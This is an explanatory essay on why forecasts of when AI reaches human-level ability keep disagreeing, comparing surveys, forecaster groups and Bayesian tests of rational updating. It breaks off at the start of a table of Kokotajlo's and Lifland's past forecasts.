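# Why views on AI timelines do not converge

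## What is an AI timeline, and what would count as convergence?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability, such as matching human experts at most work. Governments consider these forecasts when writing AI policy, as do companies and researchers when planning their work for the coming years. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work, but definitions vary, and the forecast dates depend on the definition used.

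Over the past decade most forecasters have moved their predicted dates much earlier, but they still disagree, sometimes by decades. Ignorance of the field does not explain the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Whether the disagreement is shrinking depends on how it is measured, since two forecasters can converge by one measure while diverging by another.

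### A date is a summary of a curve

In careful use, a timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for every year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published one for AI that at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord summarizes it in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median date, where the chance reaches 50%, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, is wide, running from 2027 to some time after 2050.

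"2030" therefore leaves out much of the forecast. Most people who hear "four years" will think of roughly three to five, but Kokotajlo's curve puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. On this curve, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

An April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, explains why forecasters quote the median rather than the average. Anyone who puts some probability on AGI never arriving has no finite average date, but they still have a median date if they put the chance of AGI ever arriving above 50%.

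Some surveys allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives by asking whether it will arrive and, if so, when. Readers often overlook one of the two answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the institute defines it, will exist before 2100. Assuming it will, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Someone who held those views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), so their unconditional median would be some years after 2050.

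A date also means little without a stated milestone. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because they are predicting different events.

### Updating and calibration

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. In this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, the rule is:

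new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the prior, the probability a person assigns to the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster is judging whether some milestone will arrive by 2035, and an AI system finishes a month-long engineering project alone. The forecaster might think this had an 80% chance of happening if the milestone will arrive by then and a 20% chance if it won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the forecaster started at 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises to 80%. A colleague who reads the evidence the same way but started at 10% goes from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. Both have updated correctly and in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 49. A second, independent piece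 of evidence of the same strength takes them to 94% and 64%, which narrows the gap to 30 points.

The more confident forecaster's odds stay nine times the colleague's throughout. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, expresses the same arithmetic in logarithms, where a given piece of evidence shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount, wherever they start. So in a simple case like this one, evidence that two people interpret the same way never changes the ratio between their odds. Their probabilities do eventually converge, because both approach 100%.

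Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. In an example on LessWrong, an imaginary forecaster who is 60% sure of each answer to a set of two-way questions, and gets 60% right, is perfectly calibrated but knows very little. Another, who is 99% sure and gets 90% right, knows much more but is overconfident, making ten mistakes in a hundred instead of the expected one. Testing calibration requires many settled forecasts, and AGI will arrive once or not at all, so forecasters can test their calibration only on other, nearer questions.

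### Whose forecasts

Five groups matter here.

- AI researchers answer large surveys, above all the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023.
- Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.
- Company leaders see unreleased systems and have a commercial stake; Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030.
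- Independent forecasting groups publish their reasoning and revise it in public. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, for instance, lists Kokotajlo's median as 2029 in early 2022 and 2027 that December.
- Members of the public take part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where they expect slower progress than the experts do on how long a software task AI can complete.

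### Earlier, closer, surer

The dates a group predicts can move earlier, its members' predictions can move closer together, and each member can become more certain. These changes are independent, but people often take one as a sign of another.

If everyone in a group moves their date ten years earlier, the gaps between their dates stay the same. Gaps can narrow when people move in opposite directions. Forethought notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI with a much later median, has moved earlier. These shifts brought their forecasts closer together.

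In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) distinguished "consensus", how close different people's forecasts are to each other, from "uncertainty", how wide a range of outcomes each person considers possible. They used a survey that asked professional forecasters for both a single figure and probabilities over a range of outcomes, and pointed out that either consensus or uncertainty can be high or low regardless of the other. For example, five people may all give 2035 as their AI timeline while each allows for anything from next year to the next century.

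*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) uses data from the European Central Bank's panel of forecasters between 1999 and 2014. It finds that how far a forecaster's predictions were from the others' did not reliably indicate how uncertain that forecaster was. Inflation a year ahead is much easier to forecast than AGI, and the panel gets regular feedback, so the finding may not carry over in detail. It is still a good reason not to treat agreement among forecasters as a sign of confidence.

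The two also mix when someone averages many people's distributions into one curve, as reports on surveys usually do. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) sets out how the variance of the pooled curve (the square of its standard deviation, a common measure of width) splits into two parts:

$$\text{pooled variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean date and standard deviation of person *i*'s distribution, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of everyone's $\mu_i$. The first term is the average individual uncertainty and the second is the disagreement between people.

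A pooled forecast can narrow by nearly the same amount whether people come to agree or grow surer of their separate views. Suppose two people expect to wait 10 and 20 years, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The pooled variance is 25 + 25 = 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 years. If they talk until both expect 15 years, and each is as unsure as before, the pooled standard deviation drops to 5. If they instead keep their estimates of 10 and 20 years but each grows surer, with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled variance is 4 + 25 = 29 and the standard deviation is about 5.4.

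*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) therefore reports the two spreads separately. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the aggregate curve gives a 20% chance that machines could take over all tasks or occupations by 2048. The middle half of the experts' own estimates for that year ranged from 1% to 60%. On one version of the question, about whether machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a median that falls between the clusters is close to very few experts' answers.

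### Two forecasters, 2020 and 2026

Suppose that in 2020 Ada and Ben have median dates of 2040 and 2080 for the same milestone. By 2026 Ada has moved to 2030 and Ben to 2038. The gap has fallen from 40 years to 8, which looks like substantial convergence.

The forecasts can also be compared by the wait each one implies, counted from the day it was made. In 2020, Ada's median wait was 20 years and Ben's was 60. In 2026, the waits are 4 and 12 years. Both are a fifth as long as before, so Ben still expects to wait three times as long as Ada.

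This pattern can arise if Ada and Ben agree on how much progress remains, but Ada expects AI to advance three times as fast as Ben does. If both then learn that only a fifth as much progress remains as they had thought, both waits fall to a fifth of their length. The gap between their dates shrinks from 40 years to 8, though neither has learned anything about speed, their only disagreement. If they had instead disagreed about a fixed delay, with Ben expecting a missing breakthrough to add 40 years, the same news would have left Ada with a wait of 4 years and Ben with 44.

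Real timelines seem closer to the speed case. Forethought compares the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which have the same general shape, "just stretched differently". If that holds widely, the ratio of waits is the natural measure, because it shows how much one distribution is stretched relative to another.

But the ratio is also flawed, because it can rise when nobody changes a date. If Ada and Ben had kept their 2020 dates, their waits in 2026 would be 14 and 54 years, and the ratio would have risen from 3 to 3.9. This distortion grows as Ada's date gets closer.

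A third measure is the difference between the chances Ada and Ben give to arrival by a fixed year. Their medians alone don't determine these chances, so this example assumes the simplest curve, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year. In 2020, Ada gives a 41% chance of arrival by 2035 and Ben gives 16%. In 2026, they give 79% and 41%, so by this measure they have moved apart, from a gap of 25 percentage points to one of 38.

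| Measure | 2020 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between median dates | 40 years | 8 years | Closer |
| Ratio of median waits | 3 | 3 | None |
| Gap in chance of arrival by 2035 | 25 points | 38 points | Further apart |
| Gap in chance of arrival by 2060 | 38 points | 14 points | Closer |

Which row to use depends on the question. The gap in years is useful for planning projects that take a fixed time. A power station or a doctorate takes as long to finish whichever forecaster is right, so for someone planning one, Ada and Ben have come much closer. The ratio is better for judging whether two people have come to share a view of how AI progresses. It is the stricter test, and the more relevant one for explaining why disagreement lasts.

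A decision with a deadline depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives by that date. Ord gives an example in the Forethought essay. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book loses only about a fifth of its expected value. This calculation does not use Ord's median date, 2038.

None of these measures uses the whole curve. Two people can share a median of 2035 while one is 90% sure of arrival by 2045 and the other only by 2150. Rich and Tracy use a measure that reflects this difference, the Wasserstein distance, which compares the values at which the two people's curves reach 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, and averages the gaps. For AI timelines, this distance is infinite if one person gives more weight than the other to "never", so a comparison has to stop at some horizon such as 2100.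 Comparing odds has a similar problem. Adamczewski found that for almost any year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, where odds are zero or infinite.

Two real forecasters, Kokotajlo and Ord, are in nearly the same position as Ada and Ben in 2026. Kokotajlo's median is 2030 and Ord's is 2038, for somewhat different milestones. Ord's median is three times as far away, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and each man's interval contains the other's median. Forethought attributes a substantial part of the public argument to people describing different parts of much the same probability distribution, with some stressing that AI could transform the world within a few years and others that 10 to 20 years is more likely. This cannot explain all of the disagreement, because some forecasts are too far apart to fit a single distribution. Amodei was almost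 certain in 2025 of a "country of geniuses" by 2030, while Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

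## Have forecasts moved closer together as the dates moved?

In the Forethought essay, Ord observes that everyone is shortening their timelines as evidence comes in, "yet substantial disagreement remains". That is roughly right. Almost every group that has answered the same question twice gave an earlier date the second time, but the gaps between groups have not all changed in the same way. Superforecasters' dates have moved closer to those of AI experts, while the general public's have hardly changed. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus once gave later dates than AI researchers but now give much earlier ones.

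Ord draws on the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who compared what people meant by "short" and "long" timelines before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant AGI in 10 to 20 years, and a long one meant no AGI for at least 30 years, and possibly not this century. Now people with short timelines talk about the next five years, and many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline.

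The two camps are clearly closer in years, but the ratio of the waits they expect is harder to judge. If, before ChatGPT, the typical waits were 15 and 30 years, and they are now 5 and 15, the ratio has risen from two to three. But 30 years was the least that the long camp expected, and if its typical member expected 60, the ratio has fallen from four to three. Settling this requires surveys that ask the same kind of people the same question more than once, not just labels for the camps.

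### AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, made up largely of AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the groups' median dates for a 50% chance of this ranged from 2040 to 2050, with standard deviations between 110 and 200 years. A few people probably account for much of that spread. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and no early answer could balance a very late one, so each group's mean date was more than 20 years later than its median. The standard deviation is therefore a poor baseline for measuring whether forecasts have converged since.

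The surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 allow a better comparison because their questions have stayed almost the same. Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption. HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves into one, and the headline date is the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the first three surveys.

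| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait from survey year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years over the following year. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 forecast as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and noted that the wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016, though six of those years were due to the passage of time.

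The results of the 2024 survey came out in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but the announcement doesn't include an HLMI date to compare with those from previous surveys.

These dates don't show whether researchers came to agree more, because a combined forecast can move 13 years earlier while individual forecasts stay as far apart as before. Grace and colleagues describe the individual predictions in both 2022 and 2023 as covering a wide range. Their combined HLMI forecast from 2023 is also very wide, reaching 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, with a long tail after that. Adamczewski, who pools the HLMI answers with answers about automating every occupation, finds that the chance reaches 80% only in 2103. The middle half of those experts gave chances from 1%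 to 60% for 2048, which is a lot of disagreement even if the range was once wider.

Forecasts for the automation of all occupations also changed between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for this milestone, which AI Impacts calls the full automation of labour, moved from 2164 to 2116. That is a shift of 48 years, against 13 for HLMI, but the two waits shrank by almost the same proportion, 35% for full automation and 37% for HLMI. The gap between the two dates fell from 104 years to 69, yet the wait for full automation remained nearly four times as long as the wait for HLMI. Researchers seem to expect faster progress overall, without having changed how long they expect one wait to be relative to the other. In the earlier example, Ada and Ben's dates also moved closer together while their disagreement about speed stayed the same.

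Some of the 13-year shift may also reflect who answered. Each survey reaches a new sample, and in 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in an *FAQ* that groups of researchers differ in how often they reply and in what they expect. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier, so this bias by itself makes the survey's date slightly too late. Researchers can use new samples to track the profession's average, but not to tell how many individuals changed their minds.

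### The Metaculus crowd overtakes the researchers

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time. Ord reproduces a chart by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, which shows that the site's average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If the period began in 2020, the forecast date moved from roughly 2070 to roughly 2030. Sarma and colleagues report a fall of the same size for the site's AGI questions, including those that require robotics skills.

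Metaculus users and the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts both shortened their timelines, but their forecasts ended up further apart. The researchers' date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and still 2060 in the 2022 survey, and around 2020 Metaculus users put AGI about ten years later than that. By about 2025, the Metaculus date was some 17 years earlier than the researchers' most recent date, 2047.

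Two differences between the forecasts weaken this comparison somewhat. HLMI is a harder milestone than AGI as Metaculus defines it, and evidence from chatbots and coding tools may be more relevant to the easier one. The researchers' date of 2047 also comes from a 2023 survey, and a survey taken in the same year as the last Metaculus figure might have shown a smaller gap. Still, the Metaculus date moved by about 40 years and the researchers' by about 13, so only a large correction would turn that into convergence.

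The Metaculus users may not agree with each other much either. Forethought describes their combined forecast as still very broad, with an early peak and a long tail, though some of that breadth may reflect uncertainty that most users share.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of changing samples. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up in 2025 as a three-year project and says it has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that quantify what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and collect their reasons.

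The experts disagreed widely from the start. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes their forecasts on whether AI would solve, or help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less.

LEAP's eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that beats 90% of human professionals, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in the job. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. (A footnote describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical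 tasks.)

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065, show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with each other. The question was actually when more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects the panel to be slow to agree would give a later date than the one when they think AGI will arrive.

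The institute has misreported answers to this kind of question before. In its first wave, it asked what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030, but reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Comments under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, show that it corrected the wording after readers objected.

An expert median of 2050 is surprisingly late, given that Müller and Bostrom found the same median more than a decade earlier in a group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors. Their milestone was easier in some ways, since it required only the performance of a typical worker, and harder in others, since it did not exclude physical jobs. The comparison is loose, but someone who saw only these two medians would not guess that timelines had shortened.

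Wave 8 does not include the panel's earlier AGI forecasts, so the best evidence of change comes from the one question the institute repeated from its first wave, in the summer of 2025. The question is about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans. The table gives the average expected level for people who answered both times, and the resulting gaps.

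| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap, experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap, experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |
| Gap, superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

All three groups moved up. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, the gap between experts and the public grew by about a fifth, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. In 2025 the superforecasters were about midway between the other two groups, and nine months later they were close to the experts.

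One possible reason is that superforecasters had a larger error to correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had. By that reasoning, the public had just as much reason to revise its forecasts, but it barely changed them.

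These movements are small, though, and the panel has only about 60 superforecasters. The institute reports that 74% of the repeat participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. If individual changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 points. By rough calculation, the average movements of experts and superforecasters would then differ by 0.19 points or more about one time in seven through chance alone, so the halving of the gap between them could partly be luck. The superforecasters' movement away from the public is less likely to be luck, since chance would produce a difference of 0.32 points only about one time in a hundred. The evidence for a widening gap between experts and the public is stronger than the first result but weaker than the second.

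The averages also hide a lot of movement in both directions. During nine months of rapid progress, 15% of the repeat participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Higher impact by 2040 isn't the same as an earlier AGI date, but the two usually go together. "Everyone" in Ord's observation is therefore an exaggeration, because the observation holds much better for group averages than for individuals.

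The experts show some sign of converging. The share who thought "technology of the century" (level 8) was the single most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most popular level moved up from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%, so agreement increased only a little. But a person's most likely level leaves out the rest of their forecast. The experts' average forecast still put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, so even people who agree that level 8 is most likely could disagree sharply about the chance of something much bigger.

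The next two waves did not ask for AGI dates again. Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, and the Forecasting Research Institute published it as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It covered a different subject, but the groups' forecasts followed a similar pattern. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Wave 10 was about the benefits of AI, including health and wealth.

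### The next few months and the next few years

The three groups agree much more about the near future than about what comes after it. In another Wave 8 question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest time horizon of any AI model would be by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. The time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task a model can complete at that rate, counted in the time a human expert would need. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3.

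It then asked when the horizon would reach 8 hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The first set of answers had the horizon growing from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 3.5 in about eight months, which is at least one doubling. At that pace, it would reach 8 hours before the end of 2027. So every group's median forecasts imply a slowdown soon after 2026, mild for superforecasters and drastic for the public. But many respondents may never have worked out what their first answer implied for the second.

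Agreement on the near future is weak evidence of agreement on the distant future, so a new result can surprise everyone equally and leave their long-term disagreement unchanged. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly the figure that all three groups had forecast for December. That would have surprised both an expert who expected 8 hours in 2030 and a member of the public who expected it in 2037, but it didn't obviously favour either forecast.

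### People close to the technology

The widest gaps are between people who work on AI, or follow it professionally, and everyone else. The AI Futures Project collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from volunteers, and *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The volunteers were self-selected, and most of them probably already took short timelines seriously. In November 2026, the project's own forecasters all thought it likely that a company would be able to replace its human AI researchers with AI in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That is an earlier stage than AGI as LEAP defines it, and LEAP's experts had answered six months before, but those differences can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050.

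*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and a single survey can't show whether the gap of 52 percentage points is growing. The result does show that much of the public already expects a great deal from AI within about four years.

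Sacher and colleagues asked people about their own jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because the staff's jobs probably involve far more programming and research, where AI is strongest.

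## Do individual forecasters update, and by the right amount?

Survey averages don't show how each person's forecast changed, so judging whether people respond sensibly to evidence is easier when following individuals. A few forecasters have published dated AI timelines over several years, and they have changed their minds a great deal, often in both directions. It is harder to tell whether they moved by the right amount. Nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive, so their updates have to be judged against how a rational person's probabilities behave over time.

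### What a forecaster can know about her next revision

A rational forecaster's probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she expected new evidence to raise her probability on average, she could raise it now.

A forecaster can predict which way her probability will move, though many people conclude that she can't. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is about to read an election result in the newspaper and is already 99% sure which candidate has won. She can be 99% sure that her probability will rise, but it can only rise by one point. There is also a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change, counting falls as negative, is zero.

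The same rule limits how likely a forecaster should consider large increases in her probability. She should give at most a 1 in *x* chance to its ever growing *x*-fold. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 1% chance should see at most a 10% chance of ever giving it 10%, because a 10% chance of reaching 10% already accounts for the whole 1%.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on existential risk from AI, had noticed a pattern that seemed to break these rules. When a new model such as GPT-4 came out, many people who tried it became much more worried, including some who had expected AI to improve about that fast. In one of the essay's examples, a person thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, which was then far off, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be 42%, with an 80% chance of rising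 by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. But a future model is hard to picture, so the same person might say 18% today and jump to 50% after trying it. They would have expected the model to be that capable, but their 18% didn't fully reflect that expectation.

Carlsmith admits to this mistake. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These figures implied that if he saw such AI arrive, he would give humanity about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He realised he expected to be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled the 5%.

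Forecasters can go wrong just as easily with timelines. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will manage week-long projects by next year, and knows that seeing it would make their AGI date five years earlier, should move the date most of those five years now.

This advice assumes that the later reaction will be better. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. He also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. If the earlier estimate was wrong, it is better to say "oops" and move all the way to the new estimate.

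Some people should expect to move towards a conclusion that they think is false. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which a passenger on a river boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. She should therefore expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise her chance of death to 10%, even though she will probably survive. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that AGI will arrive by 2035 unless progress stalls, and that a stall is unlikely, should raise her probability of AGI by 2035 a little after each year without a stall.

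### Testing movement against certainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the rule about averages into a test. People who follow Bayes' rule should, on average, become more certain as they change their minds. An investigator can check whether forecasters do this without knowing the right answer, or even what evidence they saw.

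The test compares two quantities. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from *p* to *q*:

$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q)$$

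The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the forecaster knows 2*p* − 1 before the evidence arrives, and *p* − *q* averages zero because the average of *q* is *p*. So the left side also averages zero, for a single revision or any series of them.

Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

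Now suppose that a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 50%, then to 30%, then to 60%.

| Revision | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Whole path | 0.22 | Up by 0.08 |

The forecaster has changed her forecast a good deal and is less certain than when she began. This could result from overreaction, where she treats each piece of news as more important than it is. Forgetting earlier evidence would have a similar effect.

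But the equality holds only on average, and a rational person's forecasts can move a lot by chance. Augenblick and Rabin derive limits on how often this can happen. By their formulas, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% could have up to a 73% chance of accumulating movement of 0.22 or more before the answer is known. Rejecting rationality with 95% confidence from one person's forecasts would require movement above about 2.2, or some 25 swings of 30 points.

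The test therefore needs many paths, so that the lucky and unlucky ones average out. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin ask for a total movement of at least 3, or about 14 paths like the one in the table. Their data far exceeded this. It came from a forecasting tournament in which over 3,000 people predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so moving a lot seems to be partly a personal trait.

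Fourteen AI forecasters would not be enough, because their forecast paths also have to be independent. They are predicting much the same event and reading the same news, so one surprising model can move all their forecasts in the same direction. A proper test would need many forecasters and many separate questions about AI, most of them settled within a few years.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) use a laboratory experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and find evidence that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, one person could update too much on each new benchmark score and too little on a large advance.

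### Long runs in one direction

If someone's AGI date moves earlier year after year, that doesn't prove they should have anticipated the next move. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of getting through the 100-day campaign without one. Each day without a gaffe makes victory slightly more likely, so a rational observer raises her forecast every day until he makes one. Half of the time he never does, and she finishes at 100% after 100 upward revisions in a row, without having made a mistake.

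The total change in a forecast matters more than the number of steps it took. Someone who in 2020 gave AGI by 2035 a 10% chance should have thought it at most one in six likely that she would ever raise that to 60%, whether in one step or twenty. If she now gives it 60%, either events surprised her or the 10% was too low. If a thousand forecasters made the same change, that is still closer to one surprise than to a thousand, since they were all watching the same technology.

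Updating too little is particularly hard to detect. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series of beliefs can be rejected as irrational for moving too little, because a rational person may happen to see only small pieces of reassuring evidence, as when a candidate gets through a campaign without a gaffe. An individual's record is therefore least able to confirm the most common suspicion about AI forecasters, that they keep shortening their timelines by too little.

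Another problem is that most published records consist of median dates. The rule about averages applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2035, whereas a median date can drift predictably even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 6.7%, which puts her median 10 years away. She can be 93% sure that a year from now AGI will not have arrived and her median will be one year later than it is now.

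It is also hard to say how big a change in date is too big. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, unless the investigator knows the range of outcomes a forecaster considered possible, any series of expected values could be likely for some rational forecaster. A ten-year jump is a much bigger change for someone who was sure of the 2030s than for someone whose distribution stretches to 2200. Changes are much easier to judge when the record allows an investigator to convert dates into the chance of arrival by a fixed year.

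### Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2018 to 2026

The fullest record comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who collected their past forecasts in January 2026. The last row of the table adds the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced that April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
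|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
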